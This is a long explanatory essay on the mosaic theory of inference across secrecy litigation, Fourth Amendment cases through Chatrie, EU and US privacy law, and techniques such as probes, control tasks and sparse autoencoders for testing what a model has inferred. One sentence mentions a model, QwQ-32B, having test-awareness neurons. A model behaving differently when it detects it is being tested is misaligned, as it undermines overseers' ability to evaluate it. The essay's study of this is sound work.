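Judges upheld secrecy in 84 of 106 rulings and rejected it in five. Excluding the 17 rulings that did not settle the matter, the government won 94% of the time. It won about three-quarters of the time even when its statement was clearly inadequate, and Perlin concludes that most courts rubber-stamp these claims.

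The study is less conclusive about whether the quality of the statements matters. The government won 9 percentage points more often with the best statements than with the worst, but Perlin found no statistically significant effect. With so few rulings, the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from 12 points in favor of the worst statements to about 30 points in favor of the best. The figures also cover all claims under Exemption 1 and don't separate out mosaic claims. Perlin left out disputes in which agencies voluntarily released more records, so a high success rate could partly mean that agencies give way before judgment when their case is weak.

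The 16 victories with inadequate statements are harder to explain away, because the judges could have asked for more information or read the documents themselves. The withheld records may have deserved protection, but the judges had little basis for knowing that.

Perlin also describes a case in which a court did look closely. In 1981 the *Washington Post* asked for records of the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, and the dispute grew to cover 2,000 documents totaling 14,000 pages. Seven years into the lawsuit, a special master, an outside expert appointed by the court, reviewed a sample. The Defense Department then re-examined some of the documents and released many of them, including one that contained the text of an Associated Press news story.

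### What a testable claim would specify

Whether a record reveals a secret depends on what the reader already has. Let S be the secret, K the pieces that an adversary already holds and x the disputed record. The record's contribution is

P(S | K, x) − P(S | K)

which is the adversary's confidence in the truth with the record, minus their confidence without it. Suppose that the record is four times as likely to look the way it does if S is true. If the other pieces have brought the adversary to 1%, the record raises this to about 4%. If they have brought the adversary to 40%, it raises it to 73%. If the adversary is already 98% sure, it adds less than two points.

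The government is therefore right that nobody can judge a record in isolation, and Pozen is right that a claim can't be tested if it leaves K open. To make a testable claim, the government would need to name the secret, under seal if necessary, list the other pieces, and identify which of them the adversary probably has. It would also need to estimate how much the disputed record adds, explain what the adversary could do with the secret, and state what finding would disprove the claim. Perlin proposes a related reform that would require agencies to report probabilities, which would at least make them commit to a number.

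An agency may need to make the claim about a group of records. In the earlier medical example, each of ten clues only doubled the odds, so a judge considering them one at a time might release all ten. The fair comparison is between an adversary who has the whole group and one who has none of it. The agency would still have to justify withholding all ten when withholding seven would keep the probability below 10%.

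### Running the test with a language model

Until recently, the only way to test such a claim was to ask experts, and experts disagree. In *Progressive*, Warren considered appointing a panel to advise him but decided it would only add to the opinions he already had. He also suggested that a panel of journalists and scientists negotiate cuts, but the magazine refused, according to the news report *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*. A language model could be more useful to a judge than another opinion, because it can attempt the same inference hundreds of times with different documents.

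In a dispute like *Halperin*, a special master could give a model all the relevant public documents and ask it to identify any covert transactions. They would then repeat the test with the legal fees added, and again with invented fees in their place. The invented fees are a control, since the mere mention of legal fees might improve the model's guesses. Suppose the model identifies the real transaction in 3 runs out of 100 with the public documents alone, 4 with the invented fees added and 45 with the real ones. The agency would have good evidence for its claim, but it would have very little if the real fees produced only 5 correct answers.

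If the model also names a false transaction in 50 of the 100 runs, an adversary would not know which answer to believe, unless the true answer recurred while the false ones varied. The special master should also try both narrow and open questions, since an adversary might begin with either. A model asked which of four companies was a CIA front has a much easier task than one asked what the documents reveal, just as Alchian had an easier task because he had only four metals to consider.

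The secret may already be in a model's training data. MKULTRA has been public for decades, so a current model might name its researchers from that data and appear to have inferred them. Running the model without any documents would catch the obvious cases. The problem may be too severe to fix for old disputes, which makes it hard to check past mosaic claims this way. Recent records that aren't in any model's training data would make a better test.

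The government's objection about hidden pieces would be weaker, but it would remain. Officials could add whatever pieces they believe the adversary holds, but not pieces they don't know about. The special master could run the model on a closed network so that neither the pieces nor the answers got out. A judge would have to decide how much weight to give the possibility that the adversary holds pieces unknown to officials, but could at least see how much of the claim depended on it.

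A failed attempt is also weaker evidence than a successful one, because it shows only that one model, with one set of instructions, did not find the secret. A better model might find it next year, and an agency can't take back a record after releasing it. A court could allow for this by using the strongest model available and letting the agency's experts write the instructions. It could then ask how much better a future model would have to be to find the secret. The case for release is stronger if the model never gets near the answer than if it keeps listing the answer among its top five guesses.

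The test might also show that the public documents are enough on their own. Withholding the disputed record would then protect very little, which is a good reason to release it. An agency could instead try to withdraw the public documents too, as the Pentagon did with its weapons test reports in July 2026.

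## What limits does the law put on conclusions drawn from lawfully held data?

Criminal defendants have used the US government's mosaic theory against it, arguing that police who record a person's public movements for a month learn far more than they would from any one trip.

The law can regulate how people collect data, what they infer from it, or how they use those inferences. American constitutional law mostly regulates collection. A narrow task model usually creates the problem after collection, when its operator already holds the data lawfully.

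### A month of driving

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so police usually need a warrant to search. Kerr (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, explains that courts traditionally decided whether a search had occurred by looking at each step of an investigation separately. If no single step was a search, neither was the investigation as a whole. For example, following a car along a public road was not a search, because anybody could see the car.

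A federal appeals court departed from this approach in *United States v. Maynard* (2010). For 28 days, police had used a GPS device to track the car of Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner they suspected of dealing cocaine. The device produced more than 2,000 pages of location data. Judge Douglas Ginsburg held that the tracking as a whole was a search even if no single reading was. A stranger might see one of Jones's trips, but the chance of a stranger seeing all of them was "essentially nil". The full record also revealed things that no single trip did. Ginsburg gave the example of a woman who visits a gynecologist and then, a few weeks later, a baby supply store. Together, the visits suggest a pregnancy that the first visit alone would not. Kerr named this reasoning the mosaic theory of the Fourth Amendment.

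The Supreme Court reviewed the case as *United States v. Jones* (2012) and agreed there had been a search, but the majority relied on the physical trespass of attaching the device to the car. Five justices, in two separate opinions, gave some support to Ginsburg's idea. Justice Alito, writing for four of them, thought a month of tracking went beyond what society expects of the police in most investigations. Justice Sotomayor asked whether people expect the government to record and aggregate their movements in a way that lets it learn their beliefs and habits more or less at will.

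In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court applied similar reasoning to phones. Without a warrant, police had obtained records of the cell towers that a robbery suspect's phone had connected to, which showed about 101 locations a day. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, because people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements". It did not decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be a search. According to *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*, a survey of later rulings, many lower courts have since focused on the kind of information the police obtained rather than the amount.

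### When does a mosaic begin?

Kerr argued that courts should reject the mosaic theory because nobody could say how much surveillance makes a mosaic. If 28 days of tracking is a search, courts would still have to decide whether 14 days is. They would also have to decide how to count the time. A device that records for one hour a day over 28 days could count as 28 days of tracking or as 28 hours. If police track a suspect for five days and then for another three a few years later, the total could be eight days or the two periods could count separately. A week of tracking also reveals much more about someone who drives all day than about someone who hardly drives. Courts would also have to decide whether to add GPS readings to phone records and card statements. Kerr expected the technology to be obsolete before they had worked out the answers.

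Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* replied that a line can be worth drawing even if it is hard to draw. It added that if the government may withhold records because small facts add up, the same reasoning should protect people whose small facts the government collects. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't solve Kerr's practical problem. Police officers have to know before switching on a device whether they need a warrant, whereas a judge in a secrecy case can take months to review a document.

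*Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014) reports a study in which Hutchins, Jebara, Zimmeck and a co-author used machine learning to test whether the mosaic theory has a scientific basis and, if so, at what point a mosaic forms. Kerr criticised that study too. One difficulty is that this point depends on the fact being inferred and on the model. If one program needs three weeks of location data to infer someone's religion and a later one needs three days, a legal limit based on the better program would fall from three weeks to three days. That would keep protection in step with technology, but officers could hardly be expected to follow the latest results.

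Kerr's own solution was for courts to decide that certain steps are always searches, however much or little the police obtain.

### What the Supreme Court decided in *Chatrie*

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and security footage suggested he had been talking on a mobile phone, but police could not identify him. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over the location records of phones that were near a certain place at a certain time. Google's Location History service logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres.

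Google first gave the police anonymised records for 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the building during one hour. For nine of them, it then supplied two hours of movements, including those outside the circle. Finally, it named three, including Okello Chatrie. A panel of the federal appeals court held that none of this was a search, because Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in two hours of data that he had voluntarily exposed to Google. When the full court reheard the case, its judges split seven to seven on whether there had been a search.

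In *Chatrie v. United States*, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held on June 29, 2026, that the police had conducted a search. Justice Kagan wrote the opinion for five of them.

The government's main argument was that two hours of data deserved no protection, because a single stop at a doctor's office does not reveal the reason for the visit. Ginsburg had conceded nearly the same point about a gynecologist visit in *Maynard*, but he used it to explain why a month of data was so much worse.

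Kagan answered that a single trip can sometimes be revealing enough, such as one to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer. Under Bayes' rule, one strong clue can outweigh many weak ones. Kagan also pointed out that the Fourth Amendment has never required a minimum amount of information. An officer who opens a front door slightly and sees only a rug has still conducted a search, and the Court's leading wiretap case involved 18 minutes of recordings.

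A footnote to the opinion raises questions much like Kerr's. If the limit were six hours, could an officer request the records from 6 a.m. to noon and then from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.? Would the limit double if state and federal investigators were both working on the case?

Aggregation still mattered to the decision, but the relevant aggregate was Google's database, not the data police took from it. The police could pick any two hours from a record of almost everywhere a user had been, for any number of users. Kagan called this a "virtual panopticon" and reasoned that choosing the most useful hours in hindsight made the records more valuable to the police without making the intrusion smaller. Because phone location records can reveal so much together, the Court protects all of them, and a defendant no longer has to show that the police obtained enough to form a mosaic.

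*Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, a commentary by the law firm Stevens & Lee, suggests that the decision may end the mosaic theory in practice. That is probably right for phone locations. For other kinds of data, which the Court has not protected as a category, defendants may still have to argue that the pieces together amount to a search. The ruling follows the method Kerr recommended in 2012, although he had argued in his 2026 *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* that obtaining Chatrie's records was probably not a search.

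Alito, who had supported limits on long-term tracking in *Jones*, dissented. He thought two hours was "surely" too short to count as a search, and noted that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Location History and that the search area centred on a public place. Only Justice Barrett joined that part of the dissent. Justice Thomas joined only the part arguing that the Court should not have decided the case, since the police had relied on a warrant in good faith and Chatrie would almost certainly lose anyway.

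Alito's strongest point was that the majority had drawn an awkward distinction. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a business. The Court applied this to bank records in 1976 and has not overruled that decision. Bank records can show donations to a church or payments to a psychiatrist, and Alito asked whether police would now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases or Google searches. Kagan answered that location records are far more revealing than bank records and that phone users don't really "share" them. But a year of someone's shopping could well reveal more than two hours of their movements, so the distinction is hard to defend if the concern is what police can infer.

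Justice Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search but would have based the decision on property. Chatrie could edit, export and delete his location history, so Gorsuch regarded it as his personal property even though Google stored it. This approach would probably give little protection against inferences, because people usually can't edit a company's conclusions about them and often don't know those conclusions exist.

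The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Even if police always need a warrant, that requirement may not limit them much. Jason Hong, a computer scientist, says judges approve the overwhelming majority of warrant applications (Macdonald, 2026, *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*).

### Buying the data and analysing it

Kerr divides surveillance into acquiring information, analysing it, and using or disclosing it. The Fourth Amendment has traditionally covered only the acquisition. In *Jones*, Alito and Sotomayor wrote of cataloguing and aggregating movements, which might have extended the Amendment to analysis. In *Chatrie*, however, the search took place when the police obtained the records. If police already hold information lawfully, the Fourth Amendment generally doesn't stop them from using a model to infer more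 from it. It also doesn't apply to a private company that draws the same conclusions for its own purposes.

Federal agencies also avoid the warrant requirement by buying data. They argue that *Carpenter* applies when the government compels a company to hand over records, not when it buys them. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* recounts reports that US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to ban agencies from buying certain data that would otherwise require a warrant, but the Senate did not take it up. A similar bill was still pending in July 2026.

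Language models make the purchased data more useful. Older software mostly linked records that shared a name or phone number. A language model can infer from the text itself who wrote a post or spoke in a transcript, much as Lermen's agent identified scientists from redacted interviews. An analyst can also start with a characteristic, such as opposition to a government policy, and ask for everyone who seems to have it. Wrong answers are also a danger because an analyst may fear blame for ignoring a correct warning more than for acting on a false one.

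This gap led to a dispute over military contracts. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to allow any lawful use, and said that the law and its own policies already barred mass surveillance of Americans. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon moved to blacklist the company, which then sued. As Just Security points out, the Pentagon's assurance means little if buying Americans' location data in bulk doesn't count as surveillance.

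According to Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment*, *Chatrie* gives no guidance on whether the government may buy such records like any other customer. The strongest argument against the practice is that it gives the government the same power to look back at anyone's movements that troubled Kagan. The strongest argument for it is that people can't easily claim privacy against the government in something any advertiser can buy. A court that took *Chatrie* seriously could reply that users didn't knowingly put their movements on sale either.

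### Data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly

European law regulates companies as well as governments, and it can apply to a conclusion even when the company collected the underlying data lawfully. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data that reveal someone's ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or trade union membership. It also prohibits processing data about a person's health, sex life or sexual orientation, among other things. The exceptions include explicit consent, but not a company's ordinary business interests.

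EU rules on sensitive data also cover data that reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly. The EU Court of Justice took this view in case C-184/20 (2022), which concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law. The law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner. The Court held that publishing the name counted as processing sensitive data, because a reader can usually deduce sexual orientation from it.

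Two later rulings are especially relevant to unrequested inference. In 2023, in a case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court held that the prohibition applies even if the revealed information is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it. In 2024, in a case about the online pharmacy Lindenapotheke, it held that a customer's order for non-prescription medicines is health data even if it is only probable that the medicines are for the customer.

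None of these rulings settles how probable the conclusion has to be. Suppose 2% of a shop's customers are pregnant. A purchase that raises the probability to 4% surely doesn't reveal a pregnancy, while a set of purchases that raises it to 90% probably does. Somewhere in between, ordinary shopping data become health data, so Kerr's objection applies here too. A very broad reading of Article 9 would cover almost all personal data, since a surname can suggest ethnic origin and a postcode can suggest religion.

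In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. A leaked draft would have limited much of Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact, which would have largely undone the Court's ruling in C-184/20. The Commission dropped that change from the published proposal and instead proposed an exception for sensitive data that remain in an AI system despite the developer's measures to keep them out. A developer who found such data would have to remove them or, if that took disproportionate effort, prevent the system from using them in its outputs and keep them from third parties. The amendments take effect only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments both approve a text. Until then, Article 9 applies as the Court has interpreted it.

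Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use biometric data, such as facial features, to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. It exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired datasets and some police work. The list doesn't include health or sex, so the ban doesn't cover a network that sorts faces into men and women. It probably doesn't cover Song and Shmatikov's gender network either, even though a probe could find race in the network's representations. An operator who used that probe to sort people by race would probably break the law.

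### Washington and California

Washington State's My Health My Data Act (2023) defines consumer health data to include information that a business derives from non-health data, by machine learning or otherwise, and processes to associate a person with a health condition. The Act also counts inferring such data as collecting it, so a business needs the person's consent unless the inference is necessary to provide something the person asked for. For example, the state attorney general's guidance treats a retailer's "pregnancy prediction score" for shoppers as health data, even if the purchases it is based on are not.

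The California Consumer Privacy Act treats inferences as personal information if a business draws them to create a profile of a consumer. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that consumers have a right to see these inferences, even those drawn from public records, although the business may keep its algorithm secret. The right to delete may not cover inferences, because it applies to information that a business collected from the consumer, and a business can argue that it produced the inference itself. California also lets consumers limit the use of their sensitive information, but only if the business processes it to infer characteristics about them.

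A business's purpose therefore matters in both states, whereas the EU Court of Justice has held it irrelevant under Article 9. A purpose requirement spares businesses from answering for everything someone could theoretically deduce from their records, but it also means that an inference nobody intended may not be covered by the law.

### Reasonable inferences and the analyst's mosaic

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) argued that European data protection law gives people more control over the data they provide than over what companies infer from it. A rejected borrower, for example, might be able to correct a wrong address but have no effective way to contest a lender's conclusion that people with similar browsing habits tend to miss payments. Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed that the law pay more attention to how companies reach their conclusions and what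 they do with them.

The proposed right would apply to high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and affect important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is accurate and statistically reliable. The person concerned could then challenge the conclusion. Accuracy alone would not be enough, since a company might accurately predict illness from data it had no good reason to use for that purpose.

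The proposal would work best for inferences that a company draws deliberately, such as a credit score, because a company can't justify an inference it doesn't know its model has made. However, a duty to explain a decision in advance might lead the company to test what its model relies on.

Securities law is much more permissive about combining facts. US law prohibits trading on material nonpublic information if someone breached a duty by using it or passing it on. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. But an analyst may combine public information with nonpublic facts that are immaterial on their own, and may trade on the conclusion even if it is material. For example, an analyst who reads a company's accounts, counts the lorries leaving its factory and learns from a manager that the canteen now opens on Saturdays could conclude that sales are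 rising sharply.

The Securities and Exchange Commission accepted the mosaic theory in 2000 when it adopted Regulation FD, which bars companies from giving important news to selected investors first. The commission explained that a company may tell an analyst an immaterial fact even if that fact, unknown to the company, completes a material mosaic. The theory is no defence if one of the pieces was itself material inside information. The hedge fund manager Raj Rajaratnam relied on it at his 2011 trial, but prosecutors played recordings of calls in which he received inside information, and the jury convicted him on all 14 counts.

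Securities law thus judges each private fact separately, while under C-184/20 a fact's legal status depends on what someone can deduce from it. The difference makes sense because the two bodies of law protect different things. Markets benefit when analysts work out what a company is worth, and a company has no private life to protect, but a shopper gains nothing comparable when a retailer works out that she is pregnant.

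### A retailer's stock forecasts

Suppose a retailer trains a model on loyalty-card records to forecast how many of each product its shops will need. Customers who start buying prenatal vitamins often buy nappies some months later, so the model forecasts nappy sales better if it detects signs of pregnancy. The model outputs only quantities, but it computes a representation of each customer's purchases, and a probe could use these representations to identify customers who are probably pregnant.

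The table shows how the rules would probably apply, assuming the retailer has customers in each place and has not obtained their explicit consent.

| Rule | The model only forecasts stock | The retailer uses a probe to find pregnant customers |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 9 | Probably applies | Applies |
| AI Act ban on biometric categorisation | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Washington's health data law | Unclear | Applies |
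| California's rules on inferences | Probably don't apply | Apply if the result goes into a customer profile |
| Proposed right to reasonable inferences | Would probably not apply | Would apply if the result affected an important decision |
| Fourth Amendment | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply, unless the retailer is acting for the government |

Under the GDPR, the retailer may have a problem before it trains any model, because after the Lindenapotheke ruling a record of someone buying prenatal vitamins could itself be health data. The model's representations are a harder case. They can reveal a pregnancy, and under the Meta ruling it doesn't matter that the retailer wasn't looking for one. But reading a pregnancy from a list of numbers takes a probe and some labelled examples, whereas a person can deduce a sexual orientation from a partner's name unaided. None of the rulings described here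 decides whether information that can only be decoded with a probe counts as revealed. If the retailer instead added up the purchases for each shop before training, the model would have no representation of any individual customer, and Article 9 would probably not apply to the model.

In Washington, it is unclear how much the retailer's purpose matters. The stock model derives something close to a pregnancy score from non-health data, but the retailer doesn't process that data to associate anyone with a pregnancy. A court could decide that the law doesn't apply until someone runs the probe, or that a number which separates pregnant customers from the others already identifies their health status, whatever the retailer uses it for. The attorney general's example doesn't settle the matter, because the retailer in it knowingly assigns a pregnancy score.

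Other laws could apply to how the retailer uses the information. If it checked the representations of job applicants who had loyalty cards and rejected those who seemed to be pregnant, it would violate US employment law, however it had obtained the information. Using the same representations to order nappies harms nobody, and most of the American rules described here would not restrict it.

The police might also want the loyalty-card records. They can probably get them without a warrant under the 1976 bank-records decision, although Alito's question about Amazon purchases shows how uncertain that has become. They could then train their own model to find pregnant customers. In a state that prosecutes abortion, investigators could look for customers whose purchases suggested a pregnancy but who later bought nothing for a baby. Many of those women would have miscarried, shopped elsewhere or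 never been pregnant.

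## How can an operator find out what a model has inferred?

Most tests need an attribute that the operator can name in advance. Somebody had thought of pregnancy, so the retailer could test whether its stock model had inferred it. But the model might also have learned to recognise customers who have just lost their jobs, and a test for pregnancy would not show that. An operator therefore has to test for the attributes it can name and also look for others worth testing for.

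### Probing for an attribute with a name

Suppose 10,000 loyalty-card customers agree to tell the retailer whether they are pregnant, and 200 say they are. The retailer runs the finished stock model on their purchases, records the model's representation of each customer, trains a probe on half of the customers and tests it on the other half. All of a customer's records have to go into the same half. Otherwise the probe might identify individual customers and reproduce their labels from training, which would look like detecting pregnancy. This is a real danger, since Song and Shmatikov's probe could often identify who had written a tweet.

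The probe's score means little without comparisons. Always answering "not pregnant" would be right 98% of the time, so the retailer should use AUC instead of accuracy. It should also train the same kind of probe on the raw purchase records. If both probes score 0.85, the purchases reveal pregnancy, but there is no sign that the model has inferred it. The retailer should also probe a copy of the network with random weights. In the chest X-ray experiments, comparisons with this baseline and with a network trained on everyday photographs showed that training to diagnose had added almost no information about race.

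The test half contains only about 100 pregnant customers, so a true AUC of 0.85 could by chance be measured as 0.81 or 0.89. The retailer should therefore repeat the whole procedure with different splits before drawing conclusions from a small difference.

### Control tasks

A powerful probe can also memorise its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this effect in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by probing ELMo, an early language model, for each word's part of speech, with 45 possible tags. They also built a control task by giving every distinct word a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can get these tags right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

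| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe scored only 0.1 points higher than the linear one on the real tags but 21.6 points higher on the random ones, so its high score on the real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which part of a model looks most informative. Linear probes were 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second.

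The retailer could adapt this control by attaching random labels to something that many customers share, such as a postcode. If the probe can memorise the labels of thousands of postcodes, some of its success may come from memorising where many pregnant customers live. Giving each customer a random label wouldn't work, because no probe could predict the labels of customers it had never seen, so even a powerful probe would score no better than guessing.

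Researchers disagree about how much control tasks show. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they don't resemble real language, in which "love" can be a noun or a verb, and that the best program for one memorises a list. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a misleading result from a control task. The paper's new probing method scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look the least selective of the methods compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. Random labels don't guarantee that the representation lacks the relevant information, because a representation that identifies the word makes any labelling based on words easier to learn.

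One control run is not enough to judge a probe's score. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) used random labels and random directions as controls, and found that they differed more in the spread of their scores than in the average. A probe that scores 60% is impressive if the controls range from 48% to 52%, but not if they range from 35% to 65%.

### Information that a limited predictor can use

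The result also depends on which probes the operator tries. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built this into a definition of information. Let Y be the attribute, Z the representation and V the set of predictors the operator allows, such as all linear probes. A predictor that gives probability p to the right answer pays a penalty of −log₂ p. H_V(Y) is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can achieve without seeing Z, and H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest it can achieve after seeing Z. The usable information is the difference:

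I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

Suppose half of the customers in a sample are pregnant. Without Z, a predictor can do no better than give each answer 50%, for a penalty of 1 bit. Suppose also that with Z, the best linear probe is always 80% sure of its answer and right 80% of the time. Its penalty is 0.32 bits when it is right and 2.32 bits when it is wrong. The average is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 0.72 bits, so Z contains 0.28 bits of usable information about pregnancy.

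If V includes every possible predictor, usable information becomes Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure in information theory. Processing can never increase mutual information, so anything a model computes from a customer's purchases has no more mutual information with pregnancy than the purchases did. Measuring mutual information therefore can't show whether a model has made an inference.

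Processing can increase usable information by putting data into a form that a limited predictor can read. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has as much Shannon information as the decrypted text, but a program that only reads ordinary language can learn almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it.

Suppose, for example, that shoppers with a certain condition buy exactly one of two products, that everyone else buys both or neither, and that all four combinations are equally common. A linear predictor given the two purchases can do no better than guess who has the condition. If a layer of the network computes "bought exactly one", a linear probe on that layer is right every time. The purchases and the layer both carry 1 bit of Shannon information about the condition, but the usable information for a linear predictor rises from 0 bits to 1.

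The operator can therefore measure usable information in both the raw input and the representation, using the same V. If the representation has more, the network has carried out part of the inference, which is close to what Baker and colleagues mean by information in a usable form. The operator still needs to compare the result with that of an untrained network, because random weights also combine inputs and some of the combinations will happen to be useful. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a refinement that measures the information Z adds beyond another variable. The retailer could use this to test whether the model has learned more about pregnancy than a customer's age would reveal.

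The choice of V, the class of models used to test for an attribute, matters most when a test finds nothing. Xu and colleagues took representations trained to hide a sensitive attribute from one class of neural networks, then tested whether other classes could predict it. On three datasets common in fairness research, the attribute was well hidden from the class used in training but not from others. Elazar and Goldberg had already found the same weakness in representations of tweets, even against a new network of the same design.

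An operator worried about leaks should try the most powerful probe it can train, because someone who steals the model's representations can use any probe. A simple probe is better for finding out what the model itself has inferred, as Barez and colleagues advise.

### Does the output depend on it?

Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the stock model uses pregnancy to forecast nappy sales. One test is to edit the input. The retailer takes real purchase histories, replaces prenatal vitamins with ordinary ones, and records how much the nappy forecast changes. Almost any edit will change the forecast a little, so the retailer also needs placebo edits, such as swapping one shampoo for another of similar price and popularity. If the forecast falls by 9% after the vitamin edit and by 1% after the placebo edits, the type of vitamin affects the forecast more than an arbitrary swap does.

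The model may still have learned only that vitamins predict nappies, without representing pregnancy. To check, the retailer can edit several unrelated signs of pregnancy, such as a sudden stop in wine purchases, and compare how much each edit changes the model's predictions before and after erasing the direction that its probe found. If the model combines these signs into a single representation of pregnancy, erasing the direction should weaken the effects of all of them. If it learned a separate rule for each product, the effects should mostly remain.

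To check the erasure, the retailer should train a new probe on what is left after removing one direction, and keep removing directions and training new probes until none beats its baseline. It should then remove the same number of random directions from another copy of the model and compare the forecasts. Forecasts for products unrelated to pregnancy, such as batteries, should barely change. Without these checks, the retailer could mistake general damage to the model for a causal effect of the erased information. A similar problem arose when suppressing QwQ-32B's test-awareness neurons also weakened its refusals directly.

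### Conclusions nobody has named

Database researchers of the 1980s and 1990s faced a version of the harder problem. A company might let a clerk see each employee's rank and the salary for each rank, but hide who earns what. The clerk could join the two permitted tables and work out each employee's salary. Researchers wrote programs that searched a database's structure, and sometimes its contents, for such indirect routes to protected information. The programs had no general knowledge, so they could account for a salary scale printed in a newspaper only if somebody had entered it as a rule.

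In *Web-Based Inference Detection*, Staddon, Golle and Zimny (2007) used the web to supply the missing knowledge. One of their examples was a biography of Osama bin Laden that the FBI had released with his name removed. It still contained the words "Saudi", "magnate", "half-brother" and "Yemen", each of which applies to many people. When they searched for the first three together, the top ten results included pages about the Bin Laden family.

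Let C be the documents that someone plans to release, R everything already public, and K(·) everything that follows from a set of documents. The new conclusions that the release makes possible are

Diff(C, R) = K(C ∪ R) − (K(C) ∪ K(R))

This is what someone can conclude from both sets together but from neither alone. Obama's rule on classifying compilations sets much the same condition.

No program can list everything that follows from a set of documents, so Staddon and colleagues used keywords to approximate those inferences. Their method picks out words that are frequent in the document but rare in English generally, then searches the web for pages containing small combinations of them. It extracts prominent words from the top results that weren't in the document and flags any that are on a list of sensitive terms. If the operator can't name sensitive terms in advance, the program can keep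 every new word and sort them by how often they come up, but a person then has to read the sorted list.

*Web-based Inference Detection* (Chow, Golle and Staddon, 2007) describes an inference as a rule that leads from one set of words, the clues, to another, the conclusion. The rule is stronger when more of the pages that contain the clues also contain the conclusion.

In one experiment, Staddon and colleagues removed the names from Wikipedia biographies of 234 people in California and 106 in Illinois. They could find almost all of the names on other sites using ten or fewer keywords. People without Wikipedia biographies would have been harder to find.

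In another, they took 30 keywords from Wikipedia's article on alcoholism and searched for all 435 pairs. The page they checked for each pair mentioned alcoholism 48% of the time, compared with 9% for pairs of general medical terms. For sexually transmitted diseases, the figures were 70% and 25%. Some pairs were highly specific, such as naltrexone and acamprosate, two drugs used to treat alcoholism. Others included vague words such as "transmit".

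The control rates are high enough to cause trouble in practice. Suppose 50 of 1,000 word pairs in a medical record point to a sexually transmitted disease. If the detector flagged 70% of those pairs and 25% of the others, it would give about 35 correct warnings and about 240 false ones, so only 13% of its warnings would be right.

It would also miss many inferences. At the time, Google allowed each account 1,000 searches a day, and the researchers used 17 accounts. Testing every combination of up to three words from a list of 20 takes 1,350 searches per biography, so they made only 20 and checked the first three results of each. They acknowledge that the program almost certainly missed inferences.

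### Asking a stronger model

A language model can now do much of this work without a search engine. The retailer could give a strong language model the purchase records its stock model receives, and ask it to list every conclusion the records support and the clues behind each one. Once a conclusion is named, the retailer can collect labels and train a probe for it.

Many of the answers will be guesses that fit almost anyone. To filter these out, the retailer can also give the model records that each combine data from several customers. If a conclusion comes up as often for these mixed records as for real people, it contains little information about any particular customer.

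The list will also have gaps. The models that rated privacy risks in photographs tended to underrate dangers that came from combined details, which are the dangers the retailer needs them to notice. The list shows what a capable reader could infer from the data, but the stock model may have inferred none of it, or something that isn't on the list.

A long list also produces false alarms. If the retailer tests 200 attributes and accepts any result that chance would produce 5% of the time, it should expect about ten false discoveries even if the model has inferred nothing. It can divide the threshold by 200, to 0.025%, or repeat every positive test on new customers. The stricter threshold makes weak but real inferences easier to miss, so repeating the tests is better when enough customers are willing to take part.

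### Searching inside the model

Sparse autoencoders start from the model's own representations, without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions D and rewrites each representation h as a combination of a few of them, h ≈ Dz, where most of the numbers in z are zero. A common way to train one is to minimise

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises using many directions at once. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each direction most strongly and try to name what they have in common. If one direction responded to customers who had recently stopped buying train tickets and work lunches, they might realise that the model had inferred that these customers had lost their jobs.

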